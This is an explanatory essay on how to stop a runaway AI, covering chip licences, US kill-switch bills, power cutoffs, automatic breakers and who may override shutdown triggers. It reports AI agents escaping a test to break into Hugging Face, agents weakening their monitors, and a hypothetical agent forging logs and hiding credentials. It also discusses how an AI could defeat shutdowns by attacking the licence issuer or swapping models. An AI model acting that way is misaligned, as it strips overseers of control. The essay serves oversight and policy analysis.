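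When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for another licence. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. If the licence passes, the chip records the number and adds the licence's cycles to its allowance, which it counts down as it runs. Otherwise it reports an error and does not compute.

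The rising serial numbers stop an owner from reusing a licence, but only if the owner can't alter the chip's record of them. The 2025 design doesn't need such a record. Each security block generates a random number so long that it will almost certainly never repeat. The owner passes this number to the issuer, who signs a licence valid only for that number. An old licence doesn't match the new number, so the block rejects it.

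In both designs, a chip loses its unused allowance when the power goes off. The firmware version can keep spare licences in memory, but the 2025 design needs a new one after every restart. A storm that cut a data center's power and internet connection would leave every chip there waiting for a licence after the power came back.

Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences, but suggests national regulators or a group of countries with an agreement. Petrie would rather not give this job to chip manufacturers, which have a conflict of interest because refusing a licence could bring them bad publicity.

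Most renewals would probably be automatic. Petrie suggests that the issuer could immediately sign requests from chips it has already approved, which would be cheap and convenient. But a server would then keep the chips running without anyone checking that all is well, and it would continue to sign even if the issuer's staff were locked out. To work as a dead-man's switch, the server would also have to stop signing unless people regularly renewed its authority to do so.

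### A day or a month

A chip receives no new licence whether the issuer refuses to renew it or an outage blocks the renewal, so it can't distinguish the two. Any licence long enough to keep honest users running through a three-day outage also lets a runaway AI keep running for three days after a refusal.

A chip with a 24-hour licence stops within a day after the issuer decides not to renew it, but a day-long outage at the issuer stops every such chip. With 30-day licences, a day-long outage stops only the chips whose licences run out that day, about 1 in 30. However, a runaway AI could keep some of its chips running for almost a month after the issuer stops renewing their licences.

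Renewing early helps a little. If a chip has a three-day licence and renews it every day, it always has at least two days left, so it can survive any outage shorter than two days.

| Licence length | When the chip renews | How long it runs after renewals stop | Chips stopped by a one-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At expiry | 0 to 24 hours | All |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 to 24 hours | All, in the last hour |
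| 3 days | Every day | 2 to 3 days | None |
| 30 days | At expiry | 0 to 30 days | 1 in 30 |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 to 30 days | None |

The figures in the table are for licences that expire at evenly spread times. If all the 30-day licences expired at the same moment, a one-day outage would usually stop nothing, but 1 time in 30 it would stop every chip. Staggering the expiry dates avoids that risk, but every one-day outage then stops a small share of the chips.

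Staggering licence expiry dates within a cluster works badly, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together. In a run on 10,000 chips with staggered 30-day licences, about 14 would expire every hour. An interruption to renewals lasting a few hours could use up the spare chips and halt the run. It would be better to give all the chips in a cluster the same expiry date and stagger the dates between clusters.

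A chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires, an option in both *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Suppose a chip runs at full speed for 24 hours, then at a tenth of its speed for 29 days, and then stops. A runaway AI would get at most 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 days' worth of full-speed computing, compared with 30 under an ordinary 30-day licence. A licence-renewal outage of less than 29 days would not completely stop any chip. Slowing chips would be a good way to limit training, which needs enormous amounts of computing power, but a slow AI could still send emails or use a stolen password.

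Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communication after an outage. Waiting for a licence to expire would be far too slow in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents gained wide access within hours. It would be quick enough to interrupt a training run that takes months.

A licence also applies to the whole chip, whatever program it is running. In July 2026 OpenAI wanted to stop one family of models. With licences alone, it would have had to let the licences for whole clusters expire, which would also have stopped everyone else's work on them. Petrie's firmware design counts cycles instead of hours, so an owner could save a chip's allowance by leaving it idle. Owners could also stockpile unused licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before they issue more.

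### Outages, old chips and stolen keys

An outage that outlasts the licences causes a false trip on every chip it affects. To prevent this, Petrie suggests emergency ways to deliver licences, such as by satellite link or on a storage device carried to the data center.

Losing the private key would be worse. In the 2025 design the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it. If the issuer lost every copy of the private key, those chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, but each extra copy makes the key easier to steal.

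The most obvious missed trip involves chips that lack the mechanism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing data-center chips will stay in use long after any new rule. Their share of the world's AI computing power would shrink as the total grew. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast of tenfold growth in two years. If all the new chips needed licences, the old ones would then provide only a tenth of the total, though that tenth would equal all the AI computing power the world had when the rule began.

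China could also keep making chips without the mechanism. CNAS argued that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this advantage is shrinking. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal for chip-security legislation, quotes a former American official who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, a developer who couldn't get licences could continue with Huawei's chips but would need roughly five times as many, which is a serious obstacle.

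Owners might also tamper with licensed chips. CNAS concedes that manufacturers did not design today's security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports one hardware expert's remark that researchers had broken every security module they could get hold of. The sealed enclosure is meant to erase the chip's secrets if it detects tampering, and it could also destroy the chip. A false alarm in that system would permanently shut down the chip.

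Petrie's security blocks make physical tampering much more laborious, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of an H100's area. But identical blocks are still vulnerable to common-cause failures. A flaw in their design might defeat them all, and a thief with the private key could write unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different designs on each chip, including one that needs no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches.

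An AI would probably target the licence issuer, since it can't easily tamper with its own chip. It might break into the server that signs licences or persuade an employee to help. Hardware licensing keeps the shutdown switch out of an AI's reach only if the issuer's computers are much better protected than the package server that OpenAI's agents took over in June.

The issuer would also have great power over everyone who depends on the chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026) says that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. The proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let that authority cut off chips after their sale if, for example, new export controls applied to them. A hospital or a bank abroad might then lose its computers because of a trade dispute. Dividing the key among several signers would make it harder for any one of them to cut off chips.

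### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, rejects the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys, but researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the chip's existence made people trust the technology less.

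NVIDIA had strong commercial reasons to be emphatic, since few Chinese customers would want a chip that Washington could switch off. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door.

CNAS had argued the year before that licences don't require back doors or secret monitoring. A back door secretly gives an outsider access to a machine, whereas a licence check can be public and doesn't let the issuer read the owner's data or run programs. CNAS (2024) added that hardware controls can be good or bad, and cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example. This module in iPhones and MacBooks blocks unauthorized software and deters theft while protecting the owner's privacy.

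CNAS is more convincing on secrecy. Unlike a licence, the Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read private messages. NVIDIA has also restricted its own products before. Petrie notes that it limited the use of some chips for cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

But NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure still holds. An iPhone doesn't need Apple to renew its permission to work every few days, so the Secure Enclave is poor evidence that a licensing system would be safe. An attacker who took the issuer offline for longer than the licences last could shut down every chip that depended on it. NVIDIA lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the things its chips run. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-center chips, which would spare most of those devices, but hospitals and airports that rent computing power from a data center would still be exposed.

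Longer licences would make such an attack harder, but they would also delay the shutdown. That delay is acceptable for smuggled chips, since a few extra weeks matter little to a ban meant to last for years. It is much less acceptable when the aim is to stop a runaway AI.

### What Congress wants and what chips can do now

American legislation has moved away from kill switches. The House version of the *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It also told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and let the department require any it considered appropriate. That could have led to a remote off-switch.

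In March 2026 a House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The version that Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drops the study of modified functionality. It doesn't ban kill switches, but it states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area).

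The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, so even if it required an off-switch, it would do nothing about a runaway AI in an American company's domestic data center.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill included the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

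Location checks are much closer to practical use than licensing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on the H100. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

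NVIDIA and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But by December 2025, NVIDIA had built software that estimates a chip's location from such delays, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. NVIDIA first planned to make the software optional. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that NVIDIA has not announced any penalties for customers who don't comply.

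NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as read-only software that collects data and cannot change how a chip operates, so it can't stop one. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, the company also told Reuters in 2025 that no feature of its chips lets it or anyone else disable them remotely.

A chip that stops reporting therefore keeps running. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could require companies to tell it when they can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, after giving them reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip's silence would then lead to an investigation.

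## American kill-switch bills and the problem of cutting the power

Licensed chips are years away, so a government that needed to stop a runaway AI soon would have to rely on existing switches. Congress spent much of the second half of 2026 arguing about who should control them.

### Who could order a shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or shut down its own model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The break-in probably drew attention to the bill rather than inspiring it, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before the announcement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* nevertheless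 presents the bill as a reaction to the break-in.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. They would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down completely. The Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting two other senior officials and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. Other conduct counts even if no one is harmed, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

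The bill does not make shutdown automatic or set a deadline in hours for it. A company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

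The government might take much longer to learn of an incident it needed to stop. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI discovered on July 19 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on August 3, three weeks after the break-in ended.

The bill might not even have covered that break-in, because it exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", as a company's lawyers would surely point out. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring in October were doing ordinary work, and the bill lists subverting a monitor as a form of lost control. The Secretary might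 therefore have had clearer authority to act over the silenced alerts than over the hacking of another company.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would quickly ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year could pay it with about 15 percent of its daily revenue of $137 million. The government could also sue, but it would have no direct access to the company's servers. DW points out that the law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

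Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a kill switch into any advanced model sold in the United States but would let them decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill on September 16 through a fast-track process that required every senator's consent, and that Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24.

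Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that whoever uses a kill switch has to act quickly and be fairly sure it is necessary. He thinks both are harder for a government official than for the people operating the model. That is a reason to prefer Kennedy's approach, but the operator also loses money by using the switch.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give the Secretary of Commerce power over development as well. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could apply to a training run like the one that got onto the internet on September 20, but only if the danger were far greater. Trahan has since revised the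 bill. Transformer reported in December that the new version would still let the government block dangerous models but had not become law.

The Kill Switch Act was in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### When nobody at the company will act

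All three bills assume that a company can stop its own AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines what would happen if the government had to cut the electricity instead. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law.

They set aside emergencies so severe that officials might ignore the law, and describe a smaller one. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new login credentials for itself under the firm's account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also sends the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring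 shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't help because its license gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't help either. The firm would be too small to qualify, the developer would have no switch to use, and the data center's owner doesn't operate the AI. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by regulation, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

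Colgan and colleagues see cutting the power as the last of six increasingly drastic responses.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has credentials nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
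| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data center companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The six layers are less safe than they sound because a single capable AI could be a common cause of failure for all of them. It might deceive the developer, frighten the data center operator and tamper with the system that carries the shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues point out that an adversarial AI would deliberately try to make these failures happen together.

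The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that officials may be unable to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the facilities that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. Another is legal uncertainty. If the companies involved refuse to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, and the agent would keep working in the meantime.

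Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. This criticism is slightly overstated for the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain working controls and Homeland Security to verify that they have carried out an order. But those controls belong to the AI company, and the bill doesn't specify what a landlord, utility or internet provider should do when the company has lost control, which is the situation the paper describes.

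### Data centers that run without the grid

Data centers have backup power so that their customers' programs keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept programs running after a data center lost its grid connection. If a utility disconnected a data center to stop an AI, the same backup system would start.

Large groups of data centers have left the grid at once in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation made 60 disconnect simultaneously, according to the Belfer Center. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 40 switched to backup power in February 2025 after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. After another outage, data centers used backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental regulator, cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers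 and Outages*.

Some new data centers will depend less on the grid even in normal times. Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) reports that companies rushing to build are increasingly using on-site generators. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. To stop an AI in such a building, someone would have to shut off the turbines or their fuel as well as the grid connection.

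Cutting the power can also endanger everyone else's supply. A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment, and the July 2024 disconnection left Virginia's grid with a sudden surplus of 1,500 megawatts. Operators had to make emergency adjustments to stop the problem from spreading. In May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the American grid, issued a formal warning about data centers. Roberts (2026) explains in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* that their abrupt swings in demand could cause widespread blackouts.

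This objection is serious for shutting down dozens of data centers at once, but much weaker for a single building. The average large data center in the Harvard study used as much power as 30,000 homes. The 40 that dropped off the grid in February 2025 had been using as much as more than a million homes, so disconnecting one average site would remove about 3 percent as much demand. An order covering many sites would need a shutdown sequence agreed with the grid operator, much as a chemical plant shuts down in fixed steps.

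It may be better to leave the power on and cut the data cables. An AI that can't reach anything outside the building is far less dangerous, and other programs there could finish saving data. But it is hard to be sure that every connection is gone, since a large data center may have several internet providers.

### A breaker that trips every week

Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, would avoid the question of who gives the order by making the shutdown automatic. Mechanical breakers with no internet connection would be installed on the power supply of every significant piece of internet infrastructure, including data centers, internet providers, mobile phone carriers and large network switches. At the same moment each week, every breaker in the world would cut the power unless the operator at that facility had intervened within the previous three hours.

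This is a dead-man's switch. Rosenfeld compares it to laboratory sprinklers that turn on unless someone overrides them, but sprinklers react to heat, and these breakers would react only to the absence of an operator. An AI would trigger them if it killed or locked out the operators, but not if it left them alone. In the Brown scenario, the firm saw nothing wrong in its logs, so the operators at its data center would have confirmed every week that all was well.

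The breakers would also be slow. An AI that took over just after the weekly deadline would have nearly seven days before the next one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours to gain wide access.

False trips would be common. Suppose the system covers 10,000 facilities and an operator misses the deadline once in 1,000 weeks, because of illness, a broken lock or a mistake about the time. On average,

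10,000 × 0.001 = 10

facilities would go dark every week, or about 520 a year. The deadline would also fall in the middle of the night for much of the world. To make accidental shutdowns rare, companies would be tempted to have a machine press the button, which would defeat the purpose, as automatic renewal would with chip licenses.

Some of the misses would also share a cause. A hurricane that kept staff from reaching their buildings during those three hours could shut down a whole region's phone networks when people needed to call for help. Somebody would then have to visit each site to restore power, without phones or internet to coordinate the work. Rosenfeld recognizes part of this problem and wants older broadcast systems ready for an internet shutdown.

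The proposal does have strengths. An AI can't hack a mechanical breaker over the internet, and an inspector can easily check that one is there. Breakers would be more useful in a few buildings that run the most powerful models than on every phone network in the world. Even there, they would have to be installed between the backup generators and the servers, or the generators would keep the servers running.

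### What a false shutdown would stop

The harm from a false shutdown depends heavily on what stops. If a hospital uses an AI model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations and only the model goes down, pharmacists can check prescriptions by hand or use an older model, though this is slower and will probably let through more errors. If the whole data center goes down, the hospital may also lose access to patient records and test results. If internet and phone networks go down too, staff can't call another hospital to ask for copies.

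Payments would follow the same pattern. A bank that loses a fraud-detection model could delay suspicious transfers and have employees review them. If it loses the data center that processes its payments, shops may have to turn away cards, and the bank will later have to work out which interrupted transfers went through. If the internet is down, the bank can't reach the shops even if its own computers are working.

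Well-run hospitals and banks keep copies of their systems in more than one place, so losing a single building shouldn't cut them off for long. An AI agent with a stolen cloud account may be able to keep itself running the same way.

The Kill Switch Act takes some account of these harms. It directs Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and allows milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. But customers also have to prepare. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. Companies aren't well prepared to stop their own agents either. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance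 professionals and found that 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had predicted.

Fear of these consequences can also make an operator wait too long to use the switch. Vermeer told USA Today that shutting down a data center stops every customer's work there and exposes the company to lawsuits. If the company isn't liable for the harm it fails to prevent, he said, it may never have a rational reason to use the switch.

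Suppose a shutdown would cost the company C = $10 million, there is a p = 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and an escape would do H = $1 billion of harm. For society as a whole, stopping is clearly right, because pH is $50 million. But if the company would have to pay only a share s of the harm, it saves money by stopping only when

spH > C.

With s at 10 percent, the left side is $5 million, so the company does better by letting the AI run. A shutdown would be in the company's interest only if it bore more than 20 percent of the harm. Kennedy's bill would ensure the company had a switch, but the company might still have little reason to use it.

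### Stopping one known site

Vermeer thinks a kill switch for a single building is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He told Hall that local measures like this could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The July break-in partly supports him, because OpenAI owned the research systems where the tests were running and could have cut them off from the internet much sooner if anyone had decided to.

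But OpenAI's experience also shows why the technically trivial part isn't enough. In July the company took ten days to stop every version of the models involved, even though it owned them all, and in September the run continued long after a person had seen the alert. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

A practical plan would start with a list of which models run in which buildings and how to disconnect each building's network, grid power and generators. It would name someone on every shift who may order a shutdown without asking a manager, and move hospital and payment systems to other sites in advance. Staff would then practice the shutdown until they could complete it in minutes. They would cut the power only if the software controls and the network cutoff had failed.

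Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a chip that stops unless it receives an approved signal every minute. This would be a much stricter version of the chip licenses that last for days, and far more vulnerable to outages.

All of this assumes that someone can find where the AI is running. Axios notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent can also keep working after it loses access to one company's model. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that stores its instructions and connects the model to its tools. A harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code. If OpenAI cuts off the harness, it can send the same instructions to a model from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. Nguyen concludes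 that the only sure way to stop such an agent is to shut down the whole internet.

That probably goes too far. The harness can switch models, but the new model might behave differently. Models varied greatly in how readily they obeyed Biyani and colleagues' stop requests, and a replacement might refuse to continue an attack. AI companies could also warn one another and block the accounts involved. Even if nobody fully stopped the agent, it would be less dangerous if it had to use a much weaker model. Nguyen is right, though, that stopping one company's model doesn't guarantee that the agent stops.

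Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Where it would be impossible, he recommends investing beforehand in defenses that leave an AI fewer systems to attack.

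In a paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics over a large area with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and sending specialized AI systems after the rogue one. He told Hall that action on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Shutting down the internet or using a pulse would also take away many of the computers and networks that people would need to coordinate their response.

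## Who can override or reset the trigger

Every automatic trigger leaves some decisions to people. The chip that Nitzberg proposed would stop unless it received a signal every minute from "the authorities", as Hall quotes him, but the quotation doesn't identify them. In the data center, someone chose how large a file transfer counts as an escape. Someone can also declare an alarm false, suspend the trigger while technicians repair the breakers, and decide when the model may run again.

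### Causing a stop and preventing one

An insider can use these decisions to stop an AI that should be running or to protect one that should be stopped.

| Decision | How an insider could cause or prolong a stop | How an insider could prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Lower it until a rival's routine backups trip it | Raise it above anything a favored model does |
| Judging an alarm | Refuse to accept that it is false | Call a real alarm false |
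| Suspending the trigger | Leave it armed during repairs that are likely to trip it | Keep it in "maintenance" while a favored model runs |
| Restarting | Demand concessions first | Restart before anyone finds the cause |

Suppose an official can shut down any company's models until a review is finished. If a company earns $5 million a day from its models and the review takes ten days, the official can cost it $50 million without proving that anything was wrong. The company would save money by giving in to almost any demand that cost less, so the official may only have to threaten a shutdown.

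Exempting a favored system from the trigger is harder to detect than shutting one down. Customers notice a shutdown within minutes, but an exemption has no visible effect until the AI does something that should have tripped the trigger. The power to prevent a shutdown therefore needs closer supervision than the power to cause one, even though shutdowns are more likely to make the news.

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court partly over who could stop a model. Anthropic's policies barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and negotiations over these limits failed. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's services, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the government's argument that Anthropic might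 disable its model or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt its red lines were being crossed.

According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied in a federal appeals court in April that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see what it was doing and had no kill switch for it. Both sides had an interest in what they told the court. But if Anthropic was right, only the Pentagon could have stopped a misaligned Claude on a classified network.

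The government could also hurt Anthropic by excluding it from contracts, without switching anything off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports the company's complaint that officials were punishing it for protected speech. As of April, Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, because two courts had ruled differently on whether to suspend the supply chain risk label.

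### Weapons that must always work and never be misused

American nuclear planners faced a similar conflict between preventing misuse and ensuring that a system would work. Feaver and Geers call this the "always-never dilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without permission. They also wanted much tighter civilian control over them than over ordinary weapons. A lock helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but it can also fail when a genuine order comes.

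The best-known American locks are permissive action links, coded devices built into the weapon. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that their main purpose was to maintain American control of weapons that were held by European allies or were so close to the front that Soviet troops might capture them. They would also stop a desperate junior officer from using one. Bellovin says they were not meant to guard against American missile crews.

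American Minuteman missiles had a different kind of lock. A panel in the underground launch center had to send the right code before the missiles would accept a launch command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about these locks. McNamara was confident that they had protected the missiles. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, said that the code was eight zeros and that all the crews knew it.

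The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's technical manuals. In the 1973 version, the code switches are normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist has the crew turn the enabling switch without first entering any other code. A 1978 revision adds a step for entering an unlock code. According to an official history of Strategic Air Command, the new equipment removed the launch center's "independent launch capability" because crews would now receive the code only with a launch order.

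This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew needed no secret from outside to unlock its missiles. The Air Force's statement could be true in a narrow sense, since nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war. Bellovin fairly complains that Blair's 2004 column confused the locks inside weapons with the controls on launching them. But the zeros didn't surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock would prevent a launch.

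The 1977 change resulted from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member nap while the other stayed awake. The new code compensated for weakening the rule that two people must always watch each other. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty before this was allowed.

An AI company could easily end up with a lock set to zeros. It might require two people to approve an override but give everyone on the night shift both passwords, so that nobody gets stuck in an emergency. Like McNamara, the executives would then believe in a safeguard that every engineer knew was useless. The company could check for this by asking one engineer to try to cancel a shutdown alone.

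Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, and both members of a crew must cast a "launch vote", according to Air Force Global Strike Command. These safeguards restrain the crews, but not the president. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair explains that a presidential order goes to the Pentagon's war room, which adds the codes and sends it directly to the crews. The president may consult the secretary of defense, who has no formal role in approving or confirming the order. An AI company could have the same gap if it has excellent controls on its engineers but its chief executive alone can order an exemption from the shutdown trigger.

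### Orders written in advance

If a weapon can only be unlocked with a code from the president, nobody can use it once the president is dead. Eisenhower dealt with this problem by authorizing a few commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes how carefully he worded the instructions to prevent anyone from assuming this authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower said only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

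The instructions covered major attacks on the United States or on large American forces abroad when there was no time to reach the president. Apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. The American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led troops had overrun American units in West Germany with conventional weapons. The authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

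Feaver and Geers see advantages in such delegation. It keeps a legal chain of command when an enemy has cut communications, costs almost nothing compared with building a network that can survive a nuclear war, and lets the president limit the authority as tightly as he likes. Passing the presidency down the line of succession instead could be far too slow, and few of the officials in that line would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

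But delegation also defeats the locks, because a commander who may have to act after losing all contact with Washington must already have everything needed to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander will necessarily be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below. Preventing such an order then depends on the commander's integrity.

A commander might stretch this authority to cover a first strike. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's instructions allowed commanders to respond to attacks, but not to start a war based on their own reading of Soviet intentions.

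Advance instructions can also fail to fit the emergency. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in certain circumstances if the president was dead or missing. An attack by one country could therefore have led the United States to destroy both. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one.

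AI companies need some delegation too, because an executive may be asleep when an agent starts breaking into other computers. Feaver and Geers thought the case for delegation was strongest for defensive weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles, which have only a short time to work and whose misuse might do less harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer on the night shift should be able to stop a model without asking anyone. Letting the same engineer exempt a model from the trigger is much riskier and seldom as urgent.

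### Gorbachev's briefcase in August 1991

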